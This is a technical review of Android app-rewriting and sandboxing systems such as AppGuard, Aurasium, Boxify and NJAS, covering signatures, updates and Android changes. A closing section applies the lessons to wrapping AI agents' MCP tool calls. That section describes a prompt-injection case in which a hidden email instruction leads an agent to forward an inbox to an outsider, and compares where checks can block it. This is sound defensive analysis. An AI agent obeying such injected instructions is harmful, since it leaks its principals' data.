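AppGuard's much lower crash rate, 0.7%, isn't directly comparable, because it excludes apps that already crashed before rewriting, and the Boxify paper doesn't report how many apps crashed without Boxify. Part of Boxify's higher rate also comes from failing safely, as Dr. Android does. A call that Boxify misses may crash the app, while a call that AppGuard misses goes through and the test records a success.

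Random taps don't show whether the other 986 apps still worked correctly. Boxify also had some known gaps in functionality. Android has no record of an app that exists only inside Boxify, so the app can't appear in the menu for sharing a photo, for example, and users have to open it through Boxify's own launcher.

### The limits that remained

Boxify's most serious limit is that an isolated process can still make system calls directly to the kernel. The kernel handles these calls according to the process's user ID, so it refuses requests for the network, but a hostile app could exploit a suitable kernel flaw to take over the phone. Backes and colleagues said Boxify was no safer than earlier systems in this respect. They hoped Android would adopt seccomp, a Linux feature that lets a program switch off system calls that another process doesn't need.

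The Broker is also an attractive target because it must hold every permission its apps might use. Since the developers couldn't predict which apps people would run, it usually held all permissions. In 2013, AppGuard's developers had criticized Mr. Hide for breaking the principle of least privilege, and the same criticism applies to Boxify. Backes and colleagues acknowledged the problem and wanted the Broker to drop permissions it didn't need, but Android didn't let a running program do this.

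This is still a good tradeoff for an app that might be hostile. AppGuard leaves the app with its permissions and puts the check where the app can tamper with it, whereas an attacker in Boxify has to find a mistake in the Broker or the kernel. But the Broker has to handle every request from every app correctly, and one serious mistake could expose everything on the phone that Boxify has permission to use.

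An app can also detect that it is running inside Boxify, for instance by checking its user ID. It could then hide its malicious behavior or refuse to run, which might persuade the user to install it normally. Backes and colleagues expected a determined attacker to succeed in detecting Boxify, although doing so doesn't give the app any more access.

### NJAS and the kernel's tracing feature

Two months after Boxify, Bianchi, Fratantonio and colleagues (2015) at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published *NJAS*, another way to monitor unmodified apps. They wanted to avoid a single program that held every permission. NJAS generates a small stub app for each app the user wants to restrict. The stub requests the same permissions as the original but contains none of its code. When the user opens the stub, it loads the code from the original app, which has to be on the phone too.

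The stub also starts a second process, the monitor, which uses ptrace, a kernel feature meant for debugging, to pause the app at each system call. The monitor can then inspect, change or block the call. Because the kernel does the pausing, this works for calls from both Java and native code. Android requires the monitor and the app to share a user ID for ptrace to work here, so the monitor has to block the calls an app could use to interfere with it.

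Pausing at every system call slows some work considerably. In a benchmark, the score for reading and writing data fell from 3,892 to 1,833, while the processor score fell only from 4,333 to 4,055. The researchers also used 20 apps by hand for about two minutes each and noticed no difference in behavior. They said the prototype didn't work with every app. It didn't support one of Android's common ways for apps to request actions from each other. A hostile app might also be able to change a call's details after the monitor checks them but before the kernel uses them.

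Bianchi and colleagues objected to Boxify's all-powerful Broker. They also objected that Boxify reimplements checks Android already performs, which its developers would have to keep correct as Android changed. They pointed out that Boxify can't block system calls an app makes directly, whereas NJAS can, and suggested using the two together, with NJAS limiting which system calls an isolated app could make.

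### Running several apps inside one

App virtualization, which runs one app inside another, became popular for a different purpose. Many people wanted two copies of the same app, for example to use two Facebook accounts at once, which Android didn't normally allow. Tools such as VirtualApp, DroidPlugin and Parallel Space made this possible by loading "guest" apps inside a host app. According to *Towards Transparent and Stealthy Android OS Sandboxing via Customizable Container-Based Virtualization* (Song, Ming and colleagues, 2021), people had downloaded Parallel Space hundreds of millions of times.

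As in Boxify, the host in these tools stands between its guests and Android, but the guests don't run in isolated processes. They all run under the host's user ID, so Android treats them as one app and the kernel no longer keeps one guest out of another's private files. The guests also share the host's permissions. A harmless-looking game may therefore be more dangerous in the same host as a banking app than if the user had installed both normally. Song and colleagues cite several studies of this "shared-everything" threat, which found that it made it much easier to steal private data and misuse permissions.

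VPBox separates apps by running several virtual phones on one device, each with its own view of the hardware. It does this by changing Android and its kernel, which Boxify's developers had set out to avoid.

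## Signatures, updates and use on real phones

Aurasium, AppGuard and Dr. Android build a new package for the app, while Boxify and NJAS run it from the developer's own package. Most of the practical problems with using a rewritten app start with the new package's signature.

### Why the signature breaks

Android packages used the same signature format as Java archives. The developer's tools compute a hash of each file in the package, list the hashes, and sign the list with the developer's private key. At installation, Android computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. If a rewriter adds even one class to the bytecode file, that file's hash no longer matches the one in the list. The rewriter can correct the list but can't produce the developer's signature for it.

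The rewriter has to sign the app with a different key, so Android treats the result as another author's work. In *RmPerm*, Aonzo, Lagorio and Merlo describe a later tool that deletes permissions from an app's manifest and replaces the calls that need them. They say users will notice only that Android treats the original and rewritten versions as two different apps. Because both have the same name, the phone can hold only one at a time.

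They don't consider this a problem, since the rewritten app is probably the safer of the two. That is fair if the user rewrites an app before installing it, which is the use they intended, but harder to accept if someone has used the app for a year.

### Replacing an app already in use

The user has to remove the original app before installing the rewritten version. AppGuard automates as much of this switch as an ordinary app can. It copies and rewrites the original package, and then the user confirms the removal of the old version and the installation of the new one.

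The user must also turn on "Unknown sources", a setting that lets the phone install apps from outside Google's store. Backes and colleagues point out that with these steps AppGuard doesn't need administrator-level control. But the setting also allows other apps from outside the store, so installing AppGuard's rewritten apps means weakening one of the phone's defenses against malware.

When the user removes an app, Android deletes its private files, including any notes or game progress stored only on the phone. AppGuard can't copy these files to the rewritten version because Android's isolation between apps prevents it from reading the original app's folder. Apps that keep everything in an online account lose little.

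AppGuard's developers seem to contradict each other about this. Their 2013 report promises automatic updates "such that no app data is lost", while in the Boxify paper Backes and colleagues say that reinstalling a rewritten app loses data. The two statements fit together if they describe different moments. Take a notes app as an illustration:

1. The phone has version 5, with the developer's signature. AppGuard rewrites it and signs it with a substitute key. The keys differ, so the user has to uninstall the original, and the notes are gone.
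2. The user writes new notes in the rewritten version 5.
3. The developer releases version 6. AppGuard rewrites it and signs it with the same substitute key. The keys match, so Android installs it as an ordinary update and the new notes stay.

If the user later wants the developer's own version back, the keys differ again and the second set of notes goes too.

Users can't uninstall the apps that come with the phone, so AppGuard can't replace them. Up to version 2.3.4, Android's own browser had a flaw that let another app run code inside the web page the user had open. AppGuard couldn't repair the browser, so von Styp-Rekowsky explains that it blocked the harmful requests in the apps that might send them. This helps only if the user has rewritten every such app.

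### Where the next version comes from

Google's store can't update a rewritten app, because the next version carries the developer's signature, which doesn't match the rewritten app's. Unless the user has another way to get updates, the app stays at the version they rewrote and keeps any security flaws it had.

AppGuard takes over the store's job of updating the apps it monitors. It checks for new versions and, when it finds one, offers to download the package, then rewrites it and replaces the installed version.

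Xu and colleagues called the signature problem "manageable" and did less about updates. They expected people to use Aurasium mostly on standalone apps from untrusted sources, where updates were uncommon. They offered a website where users could upload an app and download the rewritten version. Anyone who wanted a newer version of the app had to find it and upload it themselves.

But they were also exploring a plan in which mobile carriers' app stores would repackage every app that subscribers downloaded. Updates break when the rewritten app and its next version come from different suppliers. A carrier's store could avoid this by supplying each new version already rewritten and signed with the matching key. A company that supplied its employees' apps could do the same, and Xu and colleagues suggested setting up company phones to accept only packages that Aurasium had signed.

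### One substitute key for each developer

Rewriting can also break data sharing between apps that relies on their having the same signature. For instance, if a company's calendar app reads data from its mail app and the user rewrites only the mail app, the calendar app loses access to that data.

Signing every rewritten app with the same new key would be worse, because Android would treat them all as the work of one developer. A spying game could then request access that the mail app reserves for other apps by its own developer. Dr. Android signs with a fresh key. If each app gets its own key, the game can't get that access, but neither can the mail developer's own calendar app. The user also has to keep the key to sign the app's next version, or else uninstall the app again before installing the update.

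Aurasium and AppGuard instead use one substitute key for each original developer. Aurasium works like this:

1. It checks that the app's original signature is valid. Without this check, an attacker could alter an app, leave the developer's certificate in the package, and get it signed with that developer's substitute key.
2. It looks up the developer's certificate. If it has rewritten an app from this developer before, it uses the same substitute certificate. If not, it generates a new one at random and stores it.
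3. It signs the rewritten app with the substitute's private key.

Two apps share a signing key after rewriting if and only if they shared one before. This helps only if the user rewrites all of a developer's cooperating apps, and it fails if one of them came with the phone.

Anyone who stole a substitute key could sign a hostile "update" that Android would accept in place of the rewritten app. Xu and colleagues wanted to keep the signing service physically separate from the rest of Aurasium, with as few functions as possible and perhaps special hardware to hold the keys. They also considered deriving each substitute key from the developer's certificate and a master key. That would leave only one secret to protect, but anyone who stole it could derive all the substitute keys. AppGuard rewrites apps on the phone. Its developers say that its keys depend on the original signatures, but their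 account of the signing step doesn't explain how AppGuard protects those keys on the phone.

Users also have to trust whoever rewrites an app, because the developer's signature is gone and most users have no other way to tell whether the rewrite is malicious. Aonzo and colleagues warned that any tool that repackages apps can quietly add malicious code, and they published their source code so that others could check it.

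### Apps that check their own signature

An app can look up its signing certificate through Android and check that it is the developer's. Developers have good reason to add this check, because pirates and malware authors also repackage apps, but it can't easily distinguish an added privacy monitor from other tampering.

Such checks caused fewer than half of the 160 new crashes in AppGuard's tests, so they stopped at most about 0.3% of the tested apps. The true share may be higher, because the tests used random taps, which would miss a check that runs only at login or before a payment.

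When an app looks up its own signing certificate, AppGuard could in principle intercept the call and return the original certificate, as it returns substitute values for other data. This would defeat a protection the developer had added deliberately, and it would be less effective against the integrity checks that Google later provided outside the app.

### Forty apps for a year

Suppose someone monitors 40 apps with AppGuard and each app has 12 releases a year. AppGuard then has to rewrite 40 × 12 = 480 packages a year. If its 0.7% failure rate held for each release, about three updates a year would break (480 × 0.007 ≈ 3.4).

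The failures would probably not be spread evenly. An app that checks its signature would break at every release, and the user would learn this the first time. The 0.7% covers only crashes under random taps, not failures to install. When Aonzo and colleagues removed all privacy-related permissions from 81,000 apps, 1,786 of the rewritten packages wouldn't install although the originals did, about 2.2% of those with a working original. Their tool makes different changes from AppGuard's, but at that rate about 11 of the 480 updates would fail to install.

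Rewriting takes little computing time. AppGuard averaged 17 seconds per app in its developers' tests on a phone, so 480 rewrites a year would take a little over two hours. The user's share of the work is a greater burden, because even one prompt per release would mean about nine prompts a week.

Each prompt can also delay a security fix. The total delay is the time AppGuard takes to detect the new version, the user takes to agree to it, and AppGuard takes to rewrite it. If AppGuard checked once a day and the user took two days to respond, a fix could arrive three days late. If the rewritten version then crashed, the user could keep the old, flawed version or go back to the developer's app and lose both the monitor and the data.

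AppGuard could sometimes protect an app before its developer did. The Endomondo Sports Tracker app encrypted the user's login but then sent the login token unencrypted, so someone listening on the network could take over the account. One of AppGuard's policies encrypted the later connections too. But someone has to know about each flaw and write a policy for it, whereas an update can fix flaws the developer has never made public.

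### What the million downloads counted

Of the systems here, only AppGuard has a substantial public record. Backes SRT, a Saarland University spin-off, released it as a free download in July 2012. The university announced in April 2013 that the app had passed a million downloads (*Computer scientists' anti-spyware app surpasses one million downloads*, 2013).

Michael Backes reached that total by adding downloads from chip.de, a German technology site, to those from the company's own website. The chip.de counter showed 178,272, so more than 820,000 downloads, over four-fifths of the total, must have come from the company's site. The release gives no separate figure for that site. A magazine had also included the app on a DVD with about 230,000 copies of its January issue, but the sum Backes described didn't include these.

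AppGuard's 2013 report refers in one place to "about 1,000,000 users", which is a different claim from the number of downloads. One person may download several versions, or download the app and never open it. Others may have tried it on one app, lost their data and given up. The release gives no figure for the phones on which AppGuard was still running, or for the apps it monitored on them. It says that 93% of chip.de's users gave AppGuard a thumbs up, but that covers only people who chose to vote.

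Nearly all of those million downloads must also have been of the free version, which couldn't update the apps it monitored. The paid version, SRT AppGuard Pro, went on sale for €3.99 at the beginning of April 2013, only weeks before the announcement. The announcement lists support for updates as one of Pro's main advantages. For the first nine months, then, users had to leave their monitored apps out of date or repeat the whole process, including the data loss, for every new version.

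Von Styp-Rekowsky's December 2019 thesis still gives the number of downloads as more than one million, so either downloads had slowed sharply since 2013 or nobody had updated the count. He cites the number as evidence that people wanted better privacy controls. It is reasonable evidence of that, but much weaker evidence that rewriting worked for them.

### Google's store, Samsung's store and the end of the product

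AppGuard Pro was on Google Play from April 2013. Samsung had also invited the company to offer it in Samsung's store, and the university said it would soon be available there at the same price. It is unclear whether it ever was.

A later product description, *SRT AppGuard*, survives as a copy on a security forum. The free trial could monitor four apps, and a license key removed the limit. According to the description, monitored apps still received updates from Google Play. The product officially supported only Android 2.3 to 4.4, and the company admitted to unsolved problems on some devices with Android 5 and 6. IzzySoft's *Permissions*, an independent directory of Android apps, now lists the project as discontinued and warns that apps rebuilt by such tools usually stop receiving updates.

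When a rewriting tool is discontinued, its users have more to clean up than when an ordinary app is. According to the company's text, users could switch off monitoring for all their apps, which gives the apps back their permissions but doesn't restore the developers' signatures. Once AppGuard's update service stops, each rewritten app stays at its last version until the user uninstalls it, which deletes its data, and installs the original.

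It is also unclear when or why AppGuard left Google Play. Google's developer agreement put products like this at constant risk of removal, because section 4.4 forbade apps that interfered with other companies' property or services. AdGuard, an unrelated ad blocker, says Google began removing ad-blocking apps under this rule in March 2013 and took down AdGuard's own Android app in November 2014. Disconnect Mobile, which stopped other apps from collecting data about the user, lasted five days before Google removed it under the same section, according to ITPro's *Google under fire for banning privacy app from Play Store*.

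AppGuard changed other companies' apps and could block their advertisements. It also prompted users to install the rewritten packages, and Google's current policy forbids apps that let users install other apps. This doesn't prove that Google removed AppGuard, but a company selling such a tool could hardly rely on staying in Google's store.

### Legal doubts

In the Boxify paper, Backes and colleagues wrote that rewriting put their earlier approach in a "legal gray area" and raised concerns about illicit tampering with other people's code. Schreckling and colleagues, who worked at an institute for IT security and security law in Passau, also discussed the legal implications of their rewriting tool, URANOS.

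The legal doubt about rewriting apps comes mainly from copyright. The author of a program normally controls who may copy and adapt it, and rewriting an app involves both. The app's license may also forbid changes. One exception is in the European Union's directive on computer programs, which lets someone who has lawfully acquired a program adapt it where this is necessary to use it for its intended purpose, including to correct errors, unless the contract specifically provides otherwise. A user could argue that uploading the whole address book is an error, but the developer could reply that the app works as intended.

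Who does the rewriting probably also matters. AppGuard users change their own copy on their own phone and don't share it. Aurasium's website received a copy of the app, altered it and sent it back, which looks more like distributing a modified version of someone else's program. A carrier's store that rewrote every app for all its subscribers would face the most legal risk, although it would handle updates best.

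Most of these difficulties would disappear if the developer agreed to the changes. The developer could then sign the rewritten package with the original key, and Android would install it over the existing app as an ordinary update, keeping the user's data.

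## Android's later changes and the adoption of app wrapping

Even with a developer's consent, a monitor inside an app has to keep working as Android changes. AppGuard's second version depended on how Dalvik laid out its method records. In early 2013, AppGuard's developers wrote that they expected this layout to stay the same or any changes to be easy to adapt to. Later that year, Google offered a new runtime, ART, as an experimental option in Android 4.4, and a year after that Android 5.0 dropped Dalvik.

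### What ART changed

ART runs the same bytecode as Dalvik, but its compiler, dex2oat, translates the bytecode into machine code on the phone. At first, dex2oat compiled the whole app at installation, which made apps faster but used more storage. According to von Styp-Rekowsky, to shorten installation, Android 7.0 added a second compiler that works while the app runs.

AppGuard redirected a method by replacing the reference to its bytecode, which Dalvik followed on every call. ART normally jumps to the method's compiled machine code, so changing the bytecode reference has no effect on a compiled method. A monitor has to replace the machine code's address instead. ART keeps that address in a record whose layout differs from Dalvik's, and Google kept changing the layout in later releases. The compiler can also copy a short method's instructions directly into the code that uses it, which leaves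 no call to redirect.

Redirection was still possible. Boxify used a technique similar to AppGuard's on its own main process to sort incoming Binder messages. Backes and colleagues listed Android 5.0 and 5.1 among the versions Boxify supported. But the work was harder than AppGuard's developers had expected, and their company never officially supported any version after Android 4.4.

AppGuard's first version should have survived the change better, because it only altered calls in the app's own bytecode, and apps still came in the same bytecode format under ART. In the conclusion of his thesis, von Styp-Rekowsky writes that AppGuard was largely robust against differences between Android versions because it "relied only on public APIs", the interfaces Google intends developers to use. That fits the first version but not the second, which gained better coverage by depending on parts of Android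 that Google was free to replace.

ART did less direct harm to Aurasium's method, because compiled Java code still reaches the kernel through Android's native libraries and the C library, where Aurasium intercepts its calls. Aurasium's weak point was its dependence on the format of the Binder messages it had to decode.

### How often Binder interfaces changed

Android's build tools generally number the methods of a Binder interface in the order they appear in its definition file. If Google inserts a new method near the top, every method below it gets a new number. A monitor with the old numbers built in might then misidentify a request to send a text and let it through. If Google adds an argument before the phone number, the monitor may read the wrong value as the destination.

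To see how stable these interfaces were, von Styp-Rekowsky compared the definitions of 25 of them across 15 Android releases, from 4.1.1 to 5.0.2. He counted the methods and arguments that Google had added or removed, and the changes to argument and result types. The biggest changes came with new major versions. He called the total number of changes moderate, but concluded that anything built on these interfaces had to cope with their unreliability.

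The 25 include the location service but not ISms, the interface for text messages, so the comparison can't show how often Aurasium's check on texts would have failed. It does support the objection AppGuard's developers raised against Aurasium in 2013.

Boxify had the same problem on a larger scale, because its Broker had to interpret messages for nearly every service an app might use. Automatically generated code decoded each message into a list of named values, so the rest of the Broker could look up an argument by name, wherever it had been in the message. The generated code made up 4,242 of Boxify's 11,901 lines of Java. In 2015 Boxify ran on Android 4.1 to 5.1, which covered nine out of ten devices in use.

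Even so, someone had to update this layer for every new Android release and handle phone makers' own variants. Research groups seldom have people to do that for years. The public code for Aurasium, which Xu and colleagues released, shows little sign of having been kept up to date. It has four commits and no packaged releases, and its instructions still require Eclipse, a programming tool that Google later stopped supporting for Android.

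### Limits on private interfaces

With Android 9 in 2018, Google also began to block apps from using many of Android's private methods and fields, including through reflection and native code. Google wanted to stop apps from crashing whenever it changed Android's internals. It introduced the restrictions gradually, leaving some private interfaces available to all apps and others only to apps written for older versions of Android.

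The new rule caused the most trouble for systems like Boxify, which uses reflection on private parts of Android to replace an app's references to system services. AppGuard looks up public methods, such as openConnection(), and then changes their records directly in memory, so the rule didn't apply to most of its lookups. Aurasium changes the tables of libraries that Android has already loaded, which doesn't require calling a private Java method either. Developers found ways around the restrictions and Google blocked some of them in later releases, so anyone maintaining such a system had to keep up with deliberate restrictions as well as ordinary changes to Android.

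Other changes to Android would have helped Boxify. Android 8 applied a seccomp filter to all apps, as Boxify's developers had hoped, so hostile apps had fewer system calls to attack the kernel with. Android 13 let apps give up permissions that users had granted. The Broker could have used this feature, although a permission is removed only after the app's processes have stopped.

### Moving the checks into the compiler

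ART also created a new opportunity to change an app, when the phone compiles it to machine code. The developer's signature covers the package, and the phone verifies that signature before compiling. A modified compiler can therefore add checks to the machine code without changing the signed package. When the developer releases an update, Android accepts the signature as usual and the compiler adds the checks again.

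In 2017, von Styp-Rekowsky and four colleagues at Saarland University presented ARTist, a toolkit for changing apps in this way. CompARTist, a related system from the same university, used a modified dex2oat to separate advertising libraries from the apps that contain them. In *The ART of App Compartmentalization*, Huang, Schranz and colleagues first studied how the ten most common advertising libraries connect to their host apps. They found only a few kinds of connection, such as calls from the app to the library and notifications from the library to the app.

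CompARTist cuts the app at those connections. It moves the advertising library into a second app with its own user ID and permissions, and the compiler replaces the original calls with Binder messages between the two apps. The second app draws the advertisement over the first one's screen, so the user still sees it in the expected place. The design uses a separate process, as Mr. Hide does, but doesn't break the app's signature as Dr. Android does.

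However, an ordinary app can't make Android run its version of another app's machine code, so the system needs either elevated privileges on the phone or an app virtualization system such as Boxify. Huang and colleagues list this as its one disadvantage compared with the alternatives. The compiler solves the problem of signatures and updates, but it brings back the difficulty of getting the system onto people's phones, which rewriting had avoided. It also leaves an app's native libraries unchanged, because they are already machine code when the app is installed.

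### Permissions that users can refuse

Google was changing Android's permissions while the researchers were looking for ways around them. Android 4.2, released in November 2012, warned users when an app tried to text a premium-rate number and let them block the message. Aurasium's developers had demonstrated a similar prompt that August. Android 4.3, released in 2013, included a hidden screen called App Ops for switching off individual permissions, but Google removed it in an update that December.

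The largest change came with Android 6 in 2015. Apps written for it had to ask for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, while running, and users could revoke them later in the settings. Developers had to opt in to the new prompts at first, as von Styp-Rekowsky complained, but users could also revoke permissions from older apps. Android then generally gave those apps empty results instead of an error, much as AppGuard returned substitute values.

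Android 11 added one-time grants for location, the camera and the microphone. Android 12 let users give an app only their approximate location, even if it requested the precise one. Android 14 let users share only selected photos with an app.

Google also built some of AppGuard's other protections into Android. By default, apps written for Android 9 or later can't make unencrypted web connections, which removes much of the need for a policy that redirects those connections to encrypted ones.

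These controls are broader than the ones the researchers built. Aurasium could show the user the text and destination of a single message, while Android only lets the user decide whether an app may send messages at all. Android's permissions also still apply to the whole app, as Huang and colleagues point out, so an advertising library can use the location a user meant to share with a map.

The five narrow permissions that Jeon and colleagues built in 2012 show how uneven the overlap is:

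| Narrow permission in 2012 | Closest equivalent in Android now |
|---|---|
| Connect only to one Internet domain | None; apps get the whole Internet permission automatically at installation |
| Read one field of each contact | No such permission, though an app can ask the user to pick a contact |
| Location to within about 150 meters | Approximate location, to within about 3 square kilometers |
| Get a substitute identifier for the phone | Ordinary apps can't read the IMEI since Android 10; Android offers a more limited identifier |
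| Change only the ringtone | None; one switch covers the system settings an app may change |

The lack of per-domain limits matters most, because private data usually leaves the phone through the Internet permission. Android 7 let developers set security rules for individual domains, but these rules cover encryption and certificates and don't restrict where an app may connect.

People who want to block particular domains can use a filtering app. Huang and colleagues mention AdGuard and Adblock Plus, which can use Android's support for virtual private networks (VPNs) to pass the phone's traffic through a filter. This doesn't change any app's package or signature, and it covers connections from native code. But the filter can't normally read encrypted traffic, and it can't control access to contacts or the camera. Only one VPN can be active for a user at a time, so the filter may conflict with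 an employer's VPN.

### Apps that ask Google whether they are genuine

A rewritten app that runs perfectly on the phone may still fail because the developer's server refuses to deal with it. Google's Play Integrity service, which replaced an earlier one called SafetyNet, lets a developer check an app from outside:

1. The app asks Google Play on the phone for an integrity verdict.
2. Google returns an encrypted token, which the app passes to the developer's server.
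3. The server has the token decrypted and learns whether the app's name and signing certificate match a version that Google Play distributes. It can also learn whether the phone seems trustworthy.
4. The developer decides what to do, such as refusing a login or a payment.

A rewriting tool can deceive an app about the app's own certificate, but it still can't forge Google's token. Developers choose whether to use the service that issues the token, so many rewritten apps would be unaffected. Banking apps and games have the strongest reasons to use it, and a user might particularly want to restrict a game.

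Google now holds the signing keys for many of the apps in its store, so it can make changes that an outside rewriter can't. It offers to add code to developers' apps that checks where users installed them from, and it can sign the modified apps with the developers' keys.

### Developer verification in late 2026

A newer requirement, Google's *Android developer verification*, affects app installation. Developers must prove who they are and register their apps. Since September 30, 2026, the requirement has applied to apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, on certified devices with Android 7 or later. Certified devices, which Google has approved to run its own apps, include most Android phones outside China.

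The rest of the world follows in 2027. According to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), the rollout begins in January with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's store. Over several months, it will extend to every source of apps, including websites.

Registration links an app's package name to its developer's signing key. A rewritten weather app would have the registered name but the wrong key, and the person who rewrote it couldn't register the name because it belongs to the original developer. Free accounts for students and hobbyists let people share apps with up to 50 devices without showing government identification, but don't give them the right to use another developer's package name.

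Users will still be able to install modified apps. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* lists two ways. One is ADB, a developers' tool that usually involves connecting the phone to a computer. The other is an "advanced flow", a one-time setup in which users acknowledge the risks. Bonggolto (2026), in *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*, reports that this setup includes a 24-hour wait. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, describes the added friction as deliberate.

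A day's wait is a smaller obstacle to a determined user than losing an app's data. The wait would be a much bigger obstacle for a product like AppGuard, which had to persuade ordinary people to install rewritten apps. Google doesn't require verification for apps that an organization distributes through its own store to devices it manages.

### Wrapping by employers

App wrapping also found lasting commercial use in companies. Employers wanted to control business data on phones that often belonged to their staff, and vendors of device management software offered tools to add those controls to finished apps. One such tool, Microsoft's Intune App Wrapping Tool, can add rules to an Android app that require a PIN, stop users from copying company data into personal apps, or let the employer erase that data remotely.

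The technique resembles the researchers' systems, but Microsoft limits its use to apps that a company has written or had written for it. Companies may not use it on apps from Google Play. A typical release goes like this:

1. The company's developers produce a finished package.
2. An administrator runs the wrapping tool on it. The administrator doesn't need the source code.
3. The company signs the wrapped package with its own certificate.
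4. Intune distributes it to employees, who also need Microsoft's Company Portal app on their phones.

When a new version of the app comes out, the company wraps the new package and signs it with the same certificate, so it installs as an ordinary update. The company must repeat this for every release, but its staff do it once for everyone, whereas each AppGuard user had to handle every update on their own phone.

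Much of Microsoft's enforcement code is in the Company Portal app, so Microsoft can improve it without asking companies to wrap their apps again. The protection inside a wrapped app has much the same limits as AppGuard's, but those limits matter less when the company trusts the app's developers and mainly wants to prevent careless use of its data.

Microsoft also offers a library, the Intune App SDK, which developers build into their apps. Apps in public stores must use it, as must apps that handle work and personal accounts separately. Citrix retired its wrapping tool, the MDX Toolkit, in 2023 and told customers to use its own library instead. Microsoft still supports both methods, but its library is more capable and is the only option for most commercial apps.

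Even when an app uses the library, Microsoft's build tools still rewrite it, automatically replacing some Android classes with Intune's versions, much as RetroSkeleton did. But they do this before the developer signs the app, and the developer can test the result and fix whatever breaks.

The arrangement leaves out apps whose developers haven't cooperated. *AppBox* (2023) criticizes company management services mainly for requiring developers to include a third party's library and for offering controls that aren't fine-grained enough. AppBox is meant to let a company choose any app, even a heavily obfuscated one, from any store and apply detailed policies to it. Its creators tested it on several phones and Android versions and considered the slowdown acceptable.

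Aurasium's developers proposed something close to this for company phones in 2012. An employer can spare its staff some of the work of installing and updating such apps, but if the system changes an app's package, the developer's server may still reject the app and the legal doubts remain.

Android also took over part of this market. Since Android 5, a company can put its apps in a separate work profile on the phone, with their own data and rules. Employees can use an ordinary app from Google Play there, with its original signature and normal updates. Boxify's developers built a similar separation for business apps in 2015, but a phone with a work profile doesn't need a third-party Broker to provide it.

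### Why the rewriters declined

The best-documented reasons for moving away from app rewriting come from researchers who changed their own designs. Backes, von Styp-Rekowsky and their colleagues built Boxify to avoid the practical and legal problems of rewritten packages and the threat from native code. This explains why they moved on from AppGuard's design, but it doesn't prove why AppGuard's customers stopped using it.

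The company said in its product description that AppGuard had compatibility problems after Android 4.4. It didn't name ART as the cause, but ART is a likely one because it replaced the structures that AppGuard modified. Phone makers' changes to Android may also have contributed, since the problems affected only some devices.

Better permissions in Android probably reduced demand for app wrapping, since many people who wanted to keep an app away from their contacts could now do so in the settings. But AppGuard's company was still describing the product's support for Android 6 after those settings arrived, so the settings didn't end the product immediately. Google's store rules may also have limited adoption, but this isn't documented.

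Some commercial interest also remained. In his acknowledgments, von Styp-Rekowsky recalls negotiations in early 2016 with a major American technology company that was interested in Boxify, but he doesn't say how they ended.

Developer verification came too late to have caused the decline. By September 2026, AppGuard had gone more than a decade without officially supporting new versions of Android.

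## Wrapping third-party agent tools: what a check can see

Developers can check an AI agent's tool calls by adding a few lines to the program that runs the agent, since that program already handles each request to a tool. They can do this without rewriting the tool, breaking a signature or patching a runtime. But while Aurasium and AppGuard intercepted an app's calls to the system, most tool wrappers intercept the agent's calls to the tool and have no access to what the tool does next.

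### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces output, so other software has to act on it. An agent's developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies the arguments it accepts. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program stops the loop.

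At first, developers had to connect each tool to each agent separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gave them a common format. A supplier packages one or more tools as an MCP server, and any agent program that supports the protocol can use them. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, describe an exchange that goes roughly like this:

1. The agent program asks the server which tools it offers.
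2. The program passes their names, descriptions and schemas to the model, along with the user's task.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, and the program sends them to the server in a message called tools/call.
4. The server's code does the work, which may include reading files, starting other programs or contacting other computers.
5. The server returns a result, and the program gives it to the model.

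A wrapper can inspect the messages in steps 3 and 5, but not step 4, which happens inside the tool. The messages are easy to read. A wrapper can look up an argument by name, whereas Aurasium had to decode raw Binder data. For example, the project's own blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives a sample request from the July 2026 version that calls the tool "search" with one argument, labeled "q", whose value is "otters".

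MCP servers can run on the supplier's computers or the user's. A local server normally starts as an ordinary program under the user's account, so it can open any file the user can. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, contrast this with phones, where the system isolates apps and checks their permissions as they run. Android app rewriters tried to narrow overly broad permissions, but a local MCP server usually has no permissions to narrow because nothing separates it from the rest of the user's files and programs.

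### Three places for a check

In a tool call, the agent may request something it shouldn't, because the model made a mistake or because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The tool may also do something the agent didn't request, because it has a bug or a hostile author. The Android researchers mostly worried about the second problem, since the app was the program they didn't trust.

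A developer can put a check in the agent's own process by wrapping the function that calls the tool. If the tool is a library loaded into that process, the check and the tool share memory.

Another option is a proxy, a separate program between the agent and the tool server. The agent sends its calls to the proxy, which forwards the ones that the policy allows. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can run as a library in the agent or as a proxy. The library mode takes a few lines of code in the agent, while the proxy mode takes none but misses calls to the agent's built-in tools, which never pass through the proxy.

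The third place is around the tool's own process and credentials. A container, an isolated environment with limited files and network connections, can restrict what the tool's code reaches. Narrower credentials restrict what the tool can do on outside services. This is the closest counterpart to the Android systems, because it limits the tool's own actions. But if the tool runs on the supplier's computers, the user can't put it in a container and can control only the data and credentials they give it.

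### A mail tool limited to one company's domain

Suppose a company's agent uses a third-party mail tool, and the company wants the agent to email only addresses at example.com. The tool has a function called send_email, with arguments for the main recipients, CC recipients, BCC recipients, subject and text. It also holds a key for the company's account with a mail provider, which delivers the messages.

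A wrapper or proxy has to check that every address in the request ends in "@example.com", including those in the copy and blind-copy arguments. A pattern that looks for "example.com" anywhere in the address would also accept eve@example.com.evil.net. If the tool also accepts the name of a saved contact or mailing list, the request may not contain an address, and the wrapper or proxy would have to look up the name or refuse the request.

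Suppose the agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and it calls send_email with the outsider's address. A wrapper in the agent's process or a proxy blocks the call and returns an error, so the agent can carry on with its real task. A container doesn't help, because the tool must be able to reach the mail provider, and this message goes to the provider like any other.

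Suppose instead that the agent makes a proper request to email alice@example.com, and the tool secretly sends a copy of the text to its author's server. The wrapper and the proxy have already approved the call, because nothing in the request was wrong. A container that allows connections only to the mail provider blocks the copy.

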